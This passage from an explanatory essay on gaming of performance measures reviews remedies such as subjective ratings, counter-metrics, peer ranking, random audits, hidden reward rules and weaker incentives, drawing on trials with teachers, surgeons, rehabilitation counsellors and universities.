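That comparison supports private feedback over public report cards, but not the wider claim that paying for measured performance fails. The trials of teachers' pay in Andhra Pradesh and Rajasthan contradict that claim. Muller's argument is stronger for surgeons, who can choose their patients, than for village teachers, who could earn more only by coming to school.

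His remedy also faces Austin's objection that staff may not trust a promise to use figures only for information. Manheim describes a reading test for British pupils in their first year of formal schooling. The test was useful for finding children who might have trouble learning to read, but it soon became part of a plan to hold teachers and schools to account.

### What is wrong with a supervisor's opinion

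In the 1990s the economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel examined two faults of subjective ratings, compression and favouritism. Ratings are compressed because supervisors who have to work beside their staff tend to avoid low ratings, so good and bad workers receive nearly the same one. This happened at Kerr's insurer, which rated almost everybody "above average". Favouritism means that supervisors reward people they like, and staff learn to spend time on being liked. Firms respond by limiting supervisors' discretion with bureaucratic rules, which bring back some of the rigidity that judgement was meant to avoid.

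Correcting for compressed ratings can make favouritism worse. Suppose that two clerks differ by 10 points in real performance and their supervisor reports a difference of 2. The firm can restore the incentive by multiplying the bonus for each reported point by five. But if the supervisor adds one point to a friend's rating, that point then earns the friend as much as five points of real performance.

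Even so, judgement did well in a direct comparison. Tahir Andrabi and Christina Brown ran a trial in a chain of private schools in Pakistan, where some teachers' raises depended on their pupils' test scores and other teachers' raises depended on an evaluation by their manager. Both schemes increased test scores by about the same amount, but only the scheme based on test scores harmed pupils' social and emotional development. The managers apparently noticed and rewarded some of what the tests did not measure.

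They also worked for the schools and had reason to want them to succeed. Taxpayers and patients are in a harder position, because they have to rely on professionals to judge their own colleagues, whom they may protect. Roth, reviewing Muller's book, points out that nepotism and cronyism were widespread in many public institutions when the movement towards metrics began, so some of the distrust was deserved. In Chicago, an analysis of test data exposed the cheating teachers, after their principals had either missed the cheating or kept quiet about it.

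Outsiders can instead use figures to decide whom to examine, and leave the judgement to inspectors who visit. A surgeon with many patient deaths would have to explain his cases to specialists from another hospital, who could see that he had accepted the sickest patients, so he would have less reason to refuse them. But inspection costs far more than a table of results, and it protects patients only if the specialists are willing to condemn a member of their own profession.

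### Making a measure harder to game

Campbell hoped that several indicators would be harder to corrupt than one, but Ridgway doubted it. Manheim makes the case for more indicators. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and sport count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them reduces the pressure to drop them. But extra tests don't stop a teacher from changing pupils' wrong answers, because she can do so on every test, and they take time from lessons. The councils with 152 indicators show that a long list gives no protection if every item measures the service provided and ignores what people need.

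An additional measure is most useful when it tracks the damage the first is most likely to cause. Unintended Consequences recommends such "counter metrics", for example checking the quality of each item when a factory has to produce more of them. A count of delayed follow-up appointments could have done this at Bristol Eye Hospital. However, someone has to foresee the damage, and once the second measure is also rewarded, people will look for something else to skimp on.

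Combining indicators into one score can also hide who is doing well. Suppose School A's richer pupils average 70 marks and its poorer pupils 50, while School B does better with both groups, averaging 72 and 52. If 80 per cent of A's pupils are in the richer group and 80 per cent of B's are in the poorer group, A's overall average is 66 and B's is only 56.

**Separate tests for reward and monitoring.** The economist Derek Neal argued in 2013 that the same test cannot be used both to reward teachers and to track achievement over the years. Comparing years requires similar questions each time, and teachers who can predict the questions can drill their pupils on them. Neal would base rewards on a fresh, less predictable exam and track achievement with a separate test that has no consequences for teachers. The second test could be given to only a sample of pupils to keep the cost down. Pupils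 may not try hard on a test that doesn't matter, and the arrangement fails if ministers start to judge schools by the second test.

**Ranking against similar peers.** In 2012 Gadi Barlevy and Neal proposed paying teachers according to how each pupil ranks among pupils elsewhere who started at the same level. A girl who does better than 30 of the 49 others in her group has beaten 61 per cent of them, and her teacher's bonus depends on that figure. Only the order matters, so examiners can write an entirely new exam every year without making its marks comparable with last year's. A weak pupil can earn as much for her teacher as a strong one, and an unusually hard exam affects everybody in the group.

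Ranks cannot show whether pupils in general have learned more, because someone always comes first. This scheme therefore needs Neal's separate monitoring test. Teachers can game it by lowering the starting scores, and in small groups they could agree not to compete. Trials have had mixed results. In western China, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues found that teachers paid this way outperformed those paid by their class's average score or average gain. In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper found that a simpler scheme that paid for each pupil who passed one of several thresholds also raised scores, and was easier to run and better value for money.

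**Random audits.** Checking a few records at random costs much less than checking them all, but the penalty has to rise as the chance of getting caught falls, as with Kerr's polluter. Benjamin Olken tested audits on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. When the government raised the chance of an audit from 4 per cent to certainty, the share of spending that went missing fell by 8 percentage points. Officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, and the auditors were not checking hiring.

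A school can keep part of its reward rule hidden, for example by announcing that it will reward mathematics without saying which topic. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to prepare her class. An hour on fractions raises the class's result by three marks, and an hour on geometry raises it by two. If the school pays £5 for each mark, she earns the most, £150, by teaching only fractions. If it instead pays £10 a mark for one topic, chosen by a coin toss after the exam, teaching only fractions earns her either £300 or nothing. Spending five hours on each topic would earn her either £150 or £100.

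The average payments are the same under both rules, £150 for fractions alone and £125 for an even split. The coin toss changes only the risk, so it leads a teacher who dislikes risk to cover both topics but has no effect on one who does not mind it. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer showed in 2018 that such uncertain schemes can work better than the best fully announced one when the employer badly needs a balance between tasks. However, staff bear more risk.

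Secrecy has other drawbacks. Manheim warns that people gradually work out what counts, that managers may leak it or use it to reward their friends, and that hidden rules seem unfair. People also need to understand the goal in order to work towards it. He suggests that an organisation announce a set of measures in advance and let an uninvolved third party drop or reweight some of them afterwards. Anyone who puts all their effort into gaming one measure then risks finding that it does not count.

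Manheim says that before choosing among these designs, an organisation should decide what it wants and work out how the proposed measure would bring it about. A teacher may notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, but if she gives marks for questions, she will probably get many pointless ones. Next, the designers should imagine how they would cheat, which he calls "pre-gaming", but they should not write a rule against everything they think of. A school that rewards classroom hours may realise that teachers will skimp on preparation, but if it then prescribes hours for preparation and every other task, teachers can no longer decide what their pupils need. Finally, the organisation should set dates for reviewing the measure, since a good one can deteriorate. Manheim suggests that the effort put into design should be in proportion to what is at stake. His ratings of each technique's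 benefits and drawbacks rest on his own judgement.

### When a weaker reward loses more than it saves

Reducing a reward is the easiest remedy. It requires no new data, and it limits every kind of gaming at once, including kinds nobody has thought of. Under the economists' formula, the best reward is smaller when people can easily raise the measure without serving the goal.

Weakening the reward is a mistake when people can hardly raise the measure without doing the work and would do little work without the reward. In Rajasthan, a flat salary would have spared Seva Mandir from checking photographs, but teachers would have been absent twice as often. Weakening the reward also achieves little when most of the pressure comes from elsewhere. If a hospital abolishes its bonus for short waiting times, its managers will keep chasing the figure as long as newspapers publish it and ministers dismiss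 people over it.

Another way to reduce pressure is to ask people only to reach an acceptable standard. Manheim suggests that salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a set number of sales will be less likely to steal credit from colleagues or bully customers than those who compete to sell the most. But a standard is a threshold, and the Chicago teachers cheated most for pupils to whom a few marks could matter. A limit can even encourage people to move closer to it. Rules capping flight crews' hours led airlines to schedule crews as close to the maximum as they could, and Manheim thinks some crews may now be more tired than before.

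### The counsellors and their 60-day jobs

Kerr's rehabilitation counsellors earned credit for each disabled client who stayed in any job, suitable or not, for 60 days. Several of the remedies would help with different parts of this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unsuitable job takes five hours to find, a suitable one takes 20, and a successful placement earns £100.

| | Lasts 60 days | Pay per hour under the 60-day rule | Lasts a year | Pay per hour under a one-year rule |
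|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable job | 90% | £18.00 | 10% | £2.00 |
| Suitable job | 95% | £4.75 | 70% | £3.50 |

Under the 60-day rule, bad placements pay almost four times as well as good ones. If the agency waits a year before paying, good placements pay better, because few people stay that long in a job that doesn't suit them. But counsellors then have to wait for their money, and they lose it if the client's employer closes, even though that isn't their fault. The agency should also pay only once for each client within a given period, so that counsellors gain nothing from moving a client to another job.

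Neither change helps the severely disabled. If a suitable job for such a client takes 60 hours to find, the counsellor still earns three times as much per hour from someone more employable. Barlevy and Neal's method addresses this by comparing each client with similar clients in other offices. The counsellor will exaggerate his clients' disabilities if he assesses them himself, so someone else has to do it. Random calls to employers would expose jobs that never existed, but they would not expose what Kerr's counsellors did, because their clients were at work on the sixtieth day.

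Cutting the payment from £100 to £30 still leaves bad placements almost four times as profitable as good ones, so it helps only if counsellors also care about their clients. A counsellor who would give up £5 an hour to do right by them will choose the unsuitable job at £100, when it pays £13.25 an hour more, but look for a suitable one at £30, when the difference is about £4. A colleague who doesn't care will keep making bad placements, and the lower payment gives both of them less reason to work hard.

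Even a job that lasts a year may waste a client's abilities or make him miserable. To find out, the agency needs someone to interview clients and judge how well their jobs suit them. This should preferably be an outside specialist, since the counsellors' own supervisor may need their placements to defend her budget. A sensible scheme would probably combine a modest payment after a year, matched comparisons and a few of these interviews. Paying more for 60-day placements would make things worse, even with careful audits.

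### Universities as a testing ground

Universities are now moving in opposite directions. European funders and universities drew up an agreement in 2022 whose signatories promise to base research assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre and numbers in support. Megoran (2026), in *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, reports that universities across the United Kingdom have been subjected to "Outcomes-Based Performance Management", which evaluates individual academics against targets he considers arbitrary. Campbell had advised against this use of measurement. Megoran compares it to a police district in Tashkent, where a senior officer who was about to miss a target for rounding up vagrants told his inspectors to register their relatives, or themselves.

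Researchers could learn a good deal from these changes if universities introduced them in some departments before others, in random order. The trials in China and Tanzania compared one formula with another, and the Pakistani trial compared a formula with a manager's opinion. None compared an improved measure, a smaller reward and outside judgement on the same job with the same budget, and none lasted long enough to show which remedy would take people longest to learn to game. Such a test would be hard to run on research, because specialists who did not know which scheme a department had been under would need to read its work perhaps ten years later. It would be easier in employment offices, where a researcher could ask former clients after two years whether they were still working and whether the job suited them.
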